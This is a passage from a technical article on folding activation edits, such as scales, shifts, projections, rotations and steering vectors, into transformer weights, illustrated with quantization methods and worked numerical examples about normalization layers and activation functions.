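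x̃ = (x − z) ⊘ s,

and the next layer undoes both steps:

W(s ⊙ x̃ + z) + b = (W diag(s))x̃ + (Wz + b).

The scale goes into the columns of W and the shift into the bias. Wei and colleagues produce x̃ by changing the preceding layer. If that layer is a LayerNorm with gain γ and bias β, the gain becomes γ ⊘ s and the bias becomes (β − z) ⊘ s.

The numbers below come from applying the paper's formulas to the two coordinates of OPT-66B. Each entry of z is the midpoint of a coordinate's range, and s shrinks the centred values to between −5 and 5, since the paper's illustration uses a threshold of 5.

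| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Original range | −97 to −58 | 5.7 to 43 |
| Centre z | −77.5 | 24.35 |
| Range after the shift | −19.5 to 19.5 | −18.65 to 18.65 |
| Scale s | 3.9 | 3.73 |
| Range after both steps | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 |

Suppose a token has activation x = (−80, 30), and the next layer has a single output with weights (1, 2) and no bias. The original model computes −80 + 60 = −20. In the rescaled model, the activation is x̃ = (−0.641, 1.515), the weights are (3.9, 7.46) and the new bias is −77.5 + 48.7 = −28.8. The products of the activations and weights are −2.5 and 11.3, so the output is again −28.8 − 2.5 + 11.3 = −20.

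The range across all activations narrows from 140 to 10, which reduces the spacing between the levels of an 8-bit format from about 0.55 to about 0.04.

These models compute the same function before rounding, but rounding affects their accuracy very differently. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question, OPT-66B scores 78.7% before quantization, and guessing would score about 50%. Quantized to 6 bits, the model scores 54.7% without rescaling, 52.0% with SmoothQuant, and 77.5% with Outlier Suppression+.

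Making the activations as similar in size as possible can increase the error in the layer's output, because every factor divided out of an activation multiplies a weight. In one comparison, SmoothQuant left a mean squared rounding error of 3.65 in the activations, against 48.54 for the scaling used in Outlier Suppression+. But SmoothQuant's error in the weights was about 20 times larger, and its error in the layer's output was 3,536, against 1,335. Outlier Suppression+ therefore searches for the threshold that minimizes the output error.

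As with any edit to a layer's input, the identity holds only if every layer that takes x undoes the change. In attention, this means rescaling the columns of the query, key and value projections. In post-norm models such as BERT, the normalized vector also continues along the skip path, where Wei and colleagues have to add a multiplication and an addition at runtime.

An edit v, such as a steering vector, that was computed for x in the original model needs to be divided elementwise by s before it is added in the rescaled model, because adding v to x is the same as adding v ⊘ s to x̃. Vectors for the residual stream need no change, since the method rescales only the normalized copy that the layers read.

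### Matrices and projections

A scaling vector multiplies each coordinate of a layer's output separately, while a general matrix M can also mix coordinates. Folding M into the weight matrix W gives MW, and each row of MW is a weighted sum of the rows of W. When M is diagonal, each sum has only one term, so each row of W is multiplied by the corresponding scale factor.

The most common example is the projection that erases a direction, P = I − uuᵀ for a unit vector u. Folding it into one layer gives

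PW = W − u(uᵀW),

so the software only has to compute the row vector uᵀW and subtract a rank-one matrix. That layer then writes nothing along u.

Sentiment is a convenient direction for experiments. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that several methods for finding a sentiment direction in the residual stream give nearly the same vector. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) finds one with very little labelled data. The method runs about 50 short passages for each of nine emotion categories (including neutral) through a model, averages the hidden states in each category, and takes the direction along which the nine averages differ most.

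Radwan then removed this direction at every layer and token while the models classified film-review sentences as positive or negative.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Mean change for random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96 | 82.45 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40 | 68.58 | −0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61 | 50.46 | −0.08 |

Qwen3-8B's performance falls to chance, while the Llama model keeps most of its ability, so it must have other ways to classify sentiment. The sentiment direction clearly has a different effect from the random ones, but Radwan's estimate that the effects are 12 or more standard deviations from the random result is very rough, because each standard deviation comes from only three random directions.

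The projection has to act everywhere because later layers can put the direction back. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that in residual networks generally, blocks after a projection read the cleaned stream but add their outputs to the full one. For the same reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a direction found at layer 40 of a language model and removes it at all 80 layers. This cut the responses showing the behaviour under study from 21 of 50 to 9 in one set and from 23 of 50 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 such responses, respectively.

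Both experiments used runtime code, but a removal at every layer can also go into the weights, as in Glass and colleagues' edit against refusals. To see when the two agree exactly, write f_k(h) for what sublayer k adds to the stream when it receives h. With the projection applied after every addition, the stream follows

h_{k+1} = P(h_k + f_k(h_k)) = Ph_k + Pf_k(h_k).

The skip-path term, Ph_k, is the one that blocks most edits. But h_k has already been through P, and removing a direction twice is the same as removing it once, so Ph_k = h_k. What remains is

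h_{k+1} = h_k + Pf_k(h_k),

which is exactly what the unedited network computes if every sublayer writes Pf_k instead of f_k. The first vector in the stream needs P as well. The full list of changes is as follows.

| What writes to the stream | Change |
|---|---|
| Token embedding table | each row e_i becomes Pe_i |
| Learned position vectors, if the model adds them | each p_t becomes Pp_t |
| Attention | W_O becomes PW_O, b_O becomes Pb_O |
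| MLP | W_down becomes PW_down, b_down becomes Pb_down |

Omitting an item leaves part of the direction in place. If only the embeddings keep their component along u, every later layer still receives the sentiment of the individual word. If only the biases keep theirs, the stream has the same component along u for every token at a given depth, so the edit shifts the sentiment to a constant instead of removing it.

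The runtime edit and the folded model produce different outputs if the runtime code projects only at the end of each block. The MLP then receives whatever attention has just written along u, which the folded model removes. To match the folded model, the code must also project between attention and the MLP.

The other problem arises when a model reuses its embedding table as the output matrix. Replacing e_i with Pe_i changes the score of vocabulary item i by

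−(e_iᵀu)(uᵀx),

where x is the final normalized vector. The stream has no component along u at that point, but the gain of the final normalization layer multiplies its coordinates by different numbers and can create one. Unlike the extra term from a shift, this one varies between vocabulary items and so changes the predictions. The safe course is to store the original table separately as the output matrix.

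*SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, also folds a projection into a whole model. It first moves the mean subtraction of each LayerNorm into the layers before it. Subtracting a vector's mean from each of its coordinates is a projection that removes its component along u = (1, …, 1)/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The method multiplies every output matrix by this projection and subtracts each embedding's mean from its coordinates. The model's function doesn't change, because the LayerNorms would have removed that component anyway. The simpler RMSNorm can then replace each LayerNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) makes an equivalent replacement where a LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer.

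The projection I − AAᵀ removes several directions at once if the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. Removing two directions one after the other works only if they are perpendicular, because otherwise the second removal can bring back some of the first direction.

Partial removal is different again. Let M = I − c·uuᵀ with c = 0.5, which halves the component along u. If runtime code applies M after every addition, a contribution from an early layer shrinks by half again and again on its way up. Multiplying every writer by M halves each contribution just once. The folded model does match another runtime edit exactly, one that leaves the running sum alone and applies M to the copy that each sublayer, and finally the output layer, receives. To see this, let g_k be that running sum, so that

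g_{k+1} = g_k + f_k(Mg_k).

Multiplying both sides by M gives the recursion of the folded model, whose stream is Mg_k. This holds for any matrix M, including one that amplifies a direction. For a full projection, editing the sum and editing the copies give the same result, so the distinction rarely comes up.

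## What normalization layers allow and prevent

Most of the folds so far change a layer that writes to the residual stream. Folding an edit into the layers that read the stream is harder, because in a pre-norm model a normalization layer sits between the stream and every reader. Transformers use two kinds. For a hidden state h with d coordinates,

```
LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β
RMSNorm(h)   = γ ⊙ h / √(ms(h) + ε)
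```

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d coordinates, and LayerNorm subtracts μ from each coordinate. In RMSNorm, ms(h) is the mean of the squared coordinates. The gain γ and the shift β are learned vectors, but RMSNorm has no β. As in batch normalization, ε is a small constant.

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) introduced RMSNorm as an alternative to LayerNorm that needs less computation. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that LayerNorm helps training because of the division rather than the mean subtraction. In their experiments, RMSNorm gave similar accuracy and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. The Llama and Gemma models use RMSNorm.

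The mean subtraction, gain and shift apply the same affine map to every token, so the stored weights can absorb them. The normalization divisor differs for each token, and whether an edit can be folded into the weights depends on it.

### Edits after the division

Write n(h) for the vector just after the division, before the gain and the shift. A reader with weights W and bias b computes

W(γ ⊙ n(h) + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n(h) + (Wβ + b).

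The gain rescales the columns of W, and the shift becomes part of the bias. *FlashNorm* (Graef, Wasielewski and Clapp, 2024) uses this identity to remove the gains and shifts from trained models, which leaves fewer tensors to store and fewer operations to run. Every matrix that reads the norm's output must be changed in the same way. After the last norm, that matrix is the output matrix. If the model also uses it as the embedding table, the two must be stored separately.

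An activation edit made after the division can take the same route. Suppose someone multiplies the normalized vector by s and then adds v. The simplest place for both is the norm itself, with

γ' = s ⊙ γ and β' = s ⊙ β + v,

and this reaches all the readers at once. With RMSNorm the scale still fits into the gain, but the shift has no β to go into. It has to become a bias in each reader, W_Q v in the first, W_K v in the second and W_V v in the third, and a Llama-type model has no bias slot in any of them.

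Some models store the gain as an offset from 1. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) notes that Gemma 2 multiplies by 1 + γ, where γ is the stored vector. Folding in a scale s therefore changes the stored value to s ⊙ (1 + γ) − 1. For example, a stored 0.5 gives a gain of 1.5, so doubling the gain to 3 requires storing 2 rather than doubling the stored value to 1. Moving the gain into the readers requires setting the stored vector to zeros, because ones would double the readers' input.

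*FlashNorm* also postpones the division until after the matrix multiplication. If r is the divisor for a token, then W(h/r) = (Wh)/r, and the hardware can compute Wh and r at the same time. Graef and colleagues point out that if the linear layer has a bias, the division has to come before the bias is added. A factor that varies from token to token can't be moved past the addition of a constant, which also causes most of the trouble with shifts.

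### Folding the mean subtraction into earlier layers

The mean subtraction folds backward into the layers that write to the stream, as the previous section showed for *SliceGPT*. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* had already shown that pre-norm models compute the same function after this change, and that it reduces training and inference time by 1% to 10%. The paper also compresses the stream without loss by dropping one coordinate, which can be recovered from the others because the coordinates of a centred vector sum to zero.

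*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* extends the idea to arbitrary networks. Its algorithm checks every path into a LayerNorm by tracing it backwards. Adding centred vectors or multiplying one by a scalar gives a centred vector, so the algorithm continues back through these operations. If it reaches a linear layer, the path passes, because centring the layer's weights centres its output. If it reaches a ReLU or a softmax instead, the fold fails.

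By this test, 24 of the 25 LayerNorms in BERT fold, but none of the 25 in GPT-2 do. Every skip path in GPT-2 leads back to the embeddings, which the algorithm does not count as the output of a linear layer. Adding one mean subtraction after the embeddings allows all 25 to fold.

That extra subtraction is often avoidable, because centring the embedding table, as *SliceGPT* does, has the same effect without adding computation when the model runs. But centring removes a direction from the table, and removing any direction can change the predictions of a model that reuses the table as its output matrix. For such a model, the extra subtraction is easier unless there is room to store separate input and output tables.

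Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm in this way made inference 2% to 12% faster on an A100 GPU for models such as GPT-2, BERT and OPT, without changing their outputs. Converting each of the four models timed on that GPU took less than a tenth of a second.

LayerNorm's centring step removes the part of a steering vector v that is equal in all coordinates. Take a hidden state h = (1, 2, 6) and v = (5, −1, 2). Their means are 3 and 2, so centring turns them into (−2, −1, 3) and (3, −3, 0). The steered state h + v = (6, 1, 8) has mean 5 and becomes (1, −4, 3), which is the sum of the two centred vectors. Adding the centred steering vector (3, −3, 0) to h instead of v gives the same result. If every norm in a pre-norm model is a LayerNorm, each layer therefore receives the same normalized input with either steering vector, and a steering vector such as (2, 2, 2) has no effect on the model's output.

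After a model is converted to RMSNorm, its norms no longer subtract a mean, so a steering vector made for the original model has to be centred before it goes into a bias.

### Shifts before the division

Adding v to the residual stream changes h before the norm divides it. A two-coordinate example shows why the layers that read the norm's output cannot absorb this shift. The example uses RMSNorm without a gain, ignores ε, and sets v = (1, 0).

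| | Token with h = (3, 4) | Token with h = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor without steering | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| n(h) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0, 1.41) |
| h + v | (4, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Divisor with steering | 4 | 1 |
| n(h + v) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Change in the readers' input | (0.15, −0.13) | (1, −0.41) |

The same v changes the normalized vector by very different amounts, so no single bias in a reader fits both tokens. If r is the divisor before the shift and r' the divisor after it, the change is

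n(h + v) − n(h) = v/r' − (1 − r/r') n(h).

The first term is the steering vector divided by a number that depends on the token. The second term appears because v also changes the divisor, which rescales everything else in the stream, so the second coordinate falls for both tokens even though v is zero there.

Changing the readers' weights as well as their biases doesn't help. Consider the states (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction. RMSNorm sends both to (0.85, 1.13), so in the unedited model every reader receives the same input for both tokens and has to return the same output, whatever its weights. After the shift, the two states become (4, 4) and (7, 8), which normalize to (1, 1) and (0.93, 1.06). An exact fold would need a reader to return two different outputs for one input. (The constant ε separates the two inputs very slightly, but far too little to be of any use.)

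Adding v to the writer's bias still reproduces the edit exactly because, as in steering, v is added to the stream before the division. If the writers have no bias parameters, a bias in the readers can only approximate the edit.

The term v/r' also means that a vector of fixed size has less effect where the stream is large. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stream of a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters during training and found that its variance came to grow exponentially with depth. A vector added at an early layer therefore makes up a shrinking share of the stream at later layers, apart from any effect it has through the layers in between. This share shrinks in exactly the same way whether the vector comes from a folded bias or a runtime edit.

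### Where the norm sits

Everything above assumes a pre-norm model, but transformers place their norms in three main ways. In the table, F stands for attention or an MLP, and N and N_out are norms.

| Placement | Stream after one sublayer | Examples | Where a shift of that stream can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | h + F(N(h)) | Llama 3, first Gemma models | bias of the writer |
| Post-norm | N(h + F(h)) | original transformer, BERT | β of N |
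| Output norm as well as pre-norm | h + N_out(F(N(h))) | Gemma 2 and 3 | β of N_out, if it has one |

In a post-norm model, the norm's output is the residual stream. Both the next sublayer and the skip path start from it, so an edit to the norm's parameters reaches everything downstream. Individual coordinates are therefore easiest to scale in post-norm models. For the edit h → s ⊙ h + t, the new parameters are γ' = s ⊙ γ and β' = s ⊙ β + t.

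If γ = (2, 1), β = (0, 1), s = (3, 0.5) and t = (1, −1), then for a token with n = (1, −1), the norm returns (2, 0) and the edit changes that to (7, −1). The folded parameters γ' = (6, 0.5) and β' = (1, −0.5) give (6 + 1, −0.5 − 0.5) = (7, −1) directly.

The same wiring prevents the forward fold, because moving the gain into the layers that read the norm's output would leave the skip path without it. Wei and colleagues met this problem when they rescaled BERT. In a post-norm model, a bias on W_down is added before the norm, so it does not have the same effect as a vector added to the stream after the norm.

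### Output norms and the down-projection bias

The third placement has become common in open models. The first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), describes RMSNorm on the input of each sublayer. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists "post-norm and pre-norm with RMSNorm", where "post-norm" means a norm on the sublayer's output, not the older BERT design. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* writes Gemma 2's attention sublayer with a second norm before the addition to the stream. According to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), this change came between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, and Gemma 3 and 4 kept it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) and Kim and colleagues report output norms in OLMo 2 as well.

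These norms seem to improve training, so more models may adopt them. Kim and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 30 billion tokens each, with five random seeds per design. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average score on five benchmarks was 56.6% with norms before and after each sublayer, 53.7% with pre-norm and 45.5% with post-norm.

An output norm breaks the usual equivalence between a steering vector and a down-projection bias. Let y = W_down m be the MLP's output before the norm. Steering after the block adds N_out(y) + v to the stream, whereas a bias of v on W_down adds N_out(y + v). If the norm has no gain and v = (1, 0), the numbers from the earlier table apply.

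| | y = (3, 4) | y = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the stream under steering, N_out(y) + v | (1.85, 1.13) | (1, 1.41) |
| Added with v as a bias, N_out(y + v) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Added with 100v as a bias | (1.41, 0.05) | (1.41, 0.01) |

The last row shows an attempt to compensate with a larger bias. The MLP writes nearly the same vector for every token, and almost nothing it computed about the token remains. Steering with 100v at runtime would also add a very large vector, but it would leave N_out(y) in the sum.

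Changing W_down along with its bias cannot fix this. Without a gain, RMSNorm always returns a vector of length √d (1.41 here), but the steered output (1.85, 1.13) has length 2.17. The shift has to come after the output norm. If that norm is a LayerNorm, v can be added to its β. Gemma's output norms are RMSNorms, which have no β, so an exact fold there needs a new bias parameter after the norm, not on W_down.

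A steering vector added after a block is equivalent to a bias on the down-projection only in pre-norm models, although people often describe steering vectors this way. The mismatch between paper and code in Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues' bias-only training was harmless because the Qwen2.5 and Llama models they used have no output norms. Gemma 2 has output norms, so following the paper would train a different kind of model than running the code.

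### Multiplying the stream by one number

Multiplication of the stream runs into the skip path, as the first section explained, and in a pre-norm model the norm offers a way round it in one case. Suppose an edit multiplies the whole stream by a positive number c after block l. Each later sublayer k then computes

g_{k+1} = g_k + f_k(N(g_k)),

where g is the edited stream and f_k is everything between the norm and the addition. Multiplying a vector by c also multiplies its divisor by c, so N(c·h) = N(h). Now define ĝ = g/c and divide the equation by c:

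ĝ_{k+1} = ĝ_k + (1/c) f_k(N(ĝ_k)).

At block l, ĝ is exactly the unedited stream. From there on, it follows the model's ordinary equations, except that every sublayer's output is divided by c. The final norm gives the same result for g and ĝ, so the predictions are the same. The fold therefore divides W_O and W_down, and their biases if they have any, by c in all blocks after l.

For example, let c = 2 and h = (3, 4), and suppose the next sublayer writes (2, −4).

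| | Stream before | Sublayer writes | Stream after | After the next norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | (3, 4) | (2, −4) | (5, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Stream doubled at runtime | (6, 8) | (2, −4) | (8, 4) | (1.26, 0.63) |
| Writer halved instead | (3, 4) | (1, −2) | (4, 2) | (1.26, 0.63) |

An edit that amplifies the hidden state in effect reduces the relative contribution of every later layer. The same edit does nothing after the last block, because there are no later layers.

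The small constant ε makes the equality slightly inexact. The edited model divides g by √(ms(g) + ε), which equals dividing ĝ by √(ms(ĝ) + ε/c²), while the folded model still uses ε. With ms(ĝ) = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and c = 2, the two divisors differ by less than one part in a million. Replacing ε with ε/c² in the later norms would remove the difference, if the software allows a separate ε for each layer.

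One could instead multiply the embeddings and all the writers up to block l by c, and leave the later blocks unchanged. In a model that reuses the embedding table as its output matrix, this would also multiply every output score by c and so change the model's confidence, whereas dividing the later writers would not.

If c is negative, N(c·h) has the opposite sign before β is added, so the fold divides the later writers by c and also flips the sign of the later gains. In a model with output norms, dividing W_down by c has no effect because the output norm cancels the factor, so the fold must instead divide the gain of each later output norm by c, along with its β if it has one.

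### Rotations

The fold for a rotation Q in the first section works because RMSNorm's divisor is the same for h and Qh:

n(Qh) = Q n(h).

The same holds for reflections. Mathematicians call both kinds of matrix orthogonal, meaning QᵀQ = I.

The gains have to move into the readers before the rotation. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, make this a condition of the method, and a small example shows the reason. Let γ = (2, 1) and

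Q = (1/√2)[1 1; 1 −1].

In rotated coordinates the gain would become Q diag(γ) Qᵀ = [1.5 0.5; 0.5 1.5]. This matrix mixes the two coordinates, but a gain vector can only multiply each coordinate separately. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains stay in the normalization layers and distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only orthogonal matrices that still work are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs.

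LayerNorm adds another restriction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its mean subtraction treats the direction (1, …, 1) differently from all others. A general rotation would move that direction, so *SliceGPT* converts each LayerNorm to RMSNorm before rotating.

*QuaRot* applies the rotation rule to whole language models. Like the scaling methods in the previous section, it prepares a model for quantization by reducing extreme coordinates. The matrix Q above turns (10, 0) into (7.07, 7.07), which has the same length but no extreme coordinate. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the whole residual stream with a larger matrix of the same type and fold the rotation into the weights, so it adds no computation at inference. Some further rotations inside attention and the MLP have to run as extra code. With weights, activations and stored keys and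 values all at 4 bits, Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks whose prompts had no worked examples.

A steering vector made for the original model has to follow the rotation. In a rotated model, v becomes Qv.

*QuaRot* uses one rotation for the whole stream, while *SliceGPT* uses a different one for each block, chosen so that the least important directions line up with the last coordinates, which it then deletes. Because the rotations differ, the skip path needs an extra matrix multiplication between blocks to convert one set of coordinates into the next. Before the deletion, returning to a single rotation would remove these multiplications, but the least important directions would no longer line up with the last coordinates in every block. The smaller weight matrices save more compute than the conversions add, and on A100 GPUs *SliceGPT* cut the compute for Llama-2 70B to 66% of the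 original.

Output norms prevent folding a rotation this way. The output norm's gain sits between W_down and the stream, with no matrix after it that could hold Q. Rotating W_down rotates the vector before the gain, which gives a different result unless all the entries of the gain are equal. Post-norm models have the same problem because a gain is also the last thing applied before the stream continues.

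### Unequal scales

Multiplying the coordinates of a pre-norm stream by different numbers at one layer looks simpler than rotating it, but no exact fold is known. The method that works for rotations fails here, and the divisor is the reason. Let S = diag(2, 1) and multiply the embeddings and the early writers by S, so that the early stream is Sh instead of h. The early readers have to undo the change, so multiply their weights by S⁻¹. They then receive

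S⁻¹ n(Sh) = h/RMS(Sh),

where RMS is the square root of the mean square. The numerator is right, but the divisor comes from the stretched vector.

| | h = (3, 4) | h = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | (6, 4) | (0, 1) |
| What the readers should receive | (0.85, 1.13) | (0, 1.41) |
| What they receive | (0.59, 0.78) | (0, 1.41) |
| Ratio | 0.69 | 1 |

The ratio varies between tokens, so no further change to the readers' weights can correct it. Zhang and Sennrich make the same distinction in their analysis of RMSNorm. Multiplying the whole weight matrix before RMSNorm by one factor leaves its output unchanged, but multiplying each row by its own factor does not.

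The method works for a matrix M only if M changes the length of every vector by the same factor, so that ‖Mh‖ = c‖h‖ for all h. These matrices are the positive multiples of orthogonal matrices. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses the same family to align separately trained models before averaging their weights. It applies one rotation and one positive factor to the entire stream and adjusts the parameters that read from or write to the stream, so the model's function stays the same. A few scales also belong to the family, such as s = (2, −2), which doubles every length and can therefore be folded. The scale s = (2, 1) can't be folded because it changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors.

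The projection in the previous section is also outside the family, since it shortens some vectors and not others. It can still be folded because the runtime edit acts at every layer. Each component that reads the stream is meant to receive the projected stream normalized by its own divisor, so the fold doesn't have to correct for the change in the divisor. A scale at a single layer is different because the blocks below it must still compute what they did before.

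Until someone finds another way to fold an unequal scale at one layer, the edit has to run as extra code, but it adds little computation. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, it takes 4,096 multiplications per token. A general rotation would take almost 17 million if it ran as extra code, but it can be folded.

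## Which activation functions let a scale or a shift through

An MLP usually has no normalization layer inside it, but its activation function can also stop an edit from moving between layers. An ungated MLP, the kind in GPT-2 and BERT, computes

```
z = W_up x + b_up
a = φ(z)
y = W_down a + b_down
```

where x is the MLP's input, z is the pre-activation and a holds the hidden units. An edit to z folds into W_up and b_up, and an edit to a folds into W_down and b_down. To move an edit from one layer to the other, it has to cross φ.

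W_down can always absorb a scale on the hidden units, so the scale doesn't have to be moved across the activation function φ. Moving a shift across φ would help when the layer next to the shift has no bias term. Some quantization methods also depend on moving scales across φ.

### Scales through ReLU

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For any c ≥ 0,

max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z),

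so a non-negative scale gives the same result on either side. Negative factors fail. With c = −1 and z = 1, scaling first gives ReLU(−1) = 0, and scaling afterwards gives −1. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of removing them, also passes every non-negative factor.

Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, built a quantization method on this property. Just as with extreme activations, one channel with large weights can leave too few 8-bit levels for the others. The method therefore divides row i of the first matrix, and entry i of its bias, by

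s_i = √(r_i / r'_i),

where r_i is the range of that row and r'_i the range of column i in the next matrix. It then multiplies that column by s_i. Ranges of 16 and 1, for example, give s_i = 4, and both ranges become 4.

On MobileNetV2, an image classifier, this left full-precision accuracy at 71.70% and raised 8-bit accuracy from 0.11% to 69.91%.

### Scales through GELU and SiLU

GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Both look like ReLU with the corner rounded off, but the rounded part has a fixed width, so scaling the input doesn't scale the output by the same factor. For example, GELU(2) is about 1.95, while 2·GELU(1) is about 1.68.

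Choosing some factor other than 2 for the output doesn't help either, because the right factor depends on z.

| z | GELU(2z)/GELU(z) | SiLU(2z)/SiLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.09 |

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, measured the error from moving a scale across GELU. For a standard normal input X, they computed the root-mean-square difference between GELU(cX) and c·GELU(X). For large c, the difference approaches 0.127c, about a fifth of the root-mean-square size of c·GELU(X). For c = 2, it is about 14% of that size. Moving a scale across GELU is therefore a rough approximation even for typical inputs.

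### Which matrices commute with an activation function

Godfrey and colleagues also answer the general question. They look for invertible matrices A that have some invertible matrix B with

φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z,

where φ acts on each coordinate separately. B may differ from A, so the definition covers edits that change form as they cross. Their theorem applies to any φ that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points, which includes all the usual activation functions. It shows that A must be a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix. In other words, A can reorder the hidden units and scale each one, but it cannot mix them.

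For ReLU, a small example shows why. Suppose a row of A is (1, 1). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) force the same row of B to be (1, 1) too. If z = (1, −1), the left side is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but the right side is ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) generalizes this in a short proof. If a row has positive entries p and q, the input with q in p's position, −p in q's position and zeros elsewhere makes the left side zero and the right side pq. A row can't have a negative entry either, because an input with −1 in that entry's position and zeros elsewhere would make the left side positive and the right side zero.

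For smooth functions such as GELU, the argument uses derivatives. Each coordinate of Bφ(z) is a sum of functions of one variable, so its mixed second derivative with respect to two different coordinates of z is zero. The same derivative of φ(A_i1 z_1 + A_i2 z_2) is A_i1 A_i2 φ'' evaluated at that sum. Since φ is curved, φ'' is nonzero somewhere, so A_i1 or A_i2 must be zero.

This leaves a question about single numbers, which *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) puts in terms of pairs: for which c and b does φ(cz) = bφ(z) hold for every z? Power series settle it for GELU and SiLU. Near zero,

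```
GELU(z) = z/2 + z²/√(2π) + …
SiLU(z) = z/2 + z²/4 + …
```

Replacing z by cz multiplies the linear term by c and the quadratic term by c². Multiplying the output by b multiplies both terms by b. The two results can agree only if c = b and c² = b, so c² = c, and c is 0 or 1. A factor of 0 switches a hidden unit off, and it can be applied before or after the activation because both functions are zero at zero. The only nonzero factor that can be moved through the activation is 1. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) states the same result for nonzero factors and extends it to the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

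The same is true of a hidden unit whose pre-activations stay within a narrow range. GELU and SiLU are analytic, so their values on any interval determine them everywhere, and an identity that held on a short interval would hold for all z.

The argument does not apply to ReLU, which has no power series at zero because it has a corner there. The series for tanh starts z − z³/3, with no quadratic term, and matching coefficients gives c³ = c, which allows c = −1 as well as c = 1.

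| Activation function | Nonzero factors that can cross | Factor on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | any c > 0 | c |
| Squared ReLU | any c > 0 | c² |
| tanh, sine | 1 and −1 | c |
| GELU, SiLU | 1 | 1 |

The Nemotron language models use squared ReLU, according to *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026). With this activation, multiplying the pre-activation by 3 multiplies the hidden unit by 9. Moving a positive factor s from the hidden unit into W_up therefore means multiplying the corresponding row by √s.

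The theorem covers only linear maps, and a bias occasionally lets more edits through. For example, the logistic function satisfies φ(−z) = 1 − φ(z), so a sign flip can pass through it if the next layer has a bias that can absorb the extra constant.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the difference on a small ReLU image classifier. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix A, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when A was a permutation times positive scales than when A was a random rotation. This suggests that the later layers couldn't easily undo a rotation applied before ReLU. The experiment doesn't test exact equality, because retraining can partly compensate for any A.

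### Gated MLPs

Most current language models avoid the limit on scales because their MLPs are gated. SwiGLU, the version with SiLU, computes the hidden units as

a = silu(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x).

Only the gate branch goes through SiLU. The other branch reaches the product directly, and a scale can move along it:

s ⊙ (silu(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x) = silu(W_gate x) ⊙ (diag(s)W_up x).

The fold multiplies each row of W_up by the matching entry of s, which can be positive or negative. The same step works for GeGLU, which uses GELU in the gate. AWQ moves its scales onto W_up this way.

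Take a hidden unit whose gate branch gives 1 and whose up branch gives 3, and let s = −2.

| | Gate branch before SiLU | Up branch | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 | 3 | 0.731 × 3 = 2.19 |
| Scale at runtime | 1 | 3 | −2 × 2.19 = −4.39 |
| Scale in W_up | 1 | −6 | 0.731 × −6 = −4.39 |
| Scale in W_gate | −2 | 3 | −0.238 × 3 = −0.72 |

The last row is wrong because a scale in W_gate would have to pass through SiLU. An edit that scales the gate's pre-activation can fold into the rows of W_gate but, for the same reason, not into W_up or W_down. An edit that scales the output of W_up can fold into either W_up or W_down.

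If the gate uses ReLU instead (ReGLU), a non-negative scale on the hidden units can go into any of the three matrices. Mijoski and Karbevski note that in ReGLU, as in squared ReLU, multiplying the MLP's whole input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c², because both branches scale by c.

### Shifts

Shifts are harder to move through an activation function than scales, even for ReLU, because adding 1 to the pre-activation changes the hidden unit by an amount that depends on the pre-activation's original value.

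| z | Change in ReLU | Change in GELU | Change in SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

A bias in the next layer adds the same amount for every token, so it can't reproduce any of these columns. Rescaling the hidden unit as well doesn't help. Suppose that, for some nonzero v,

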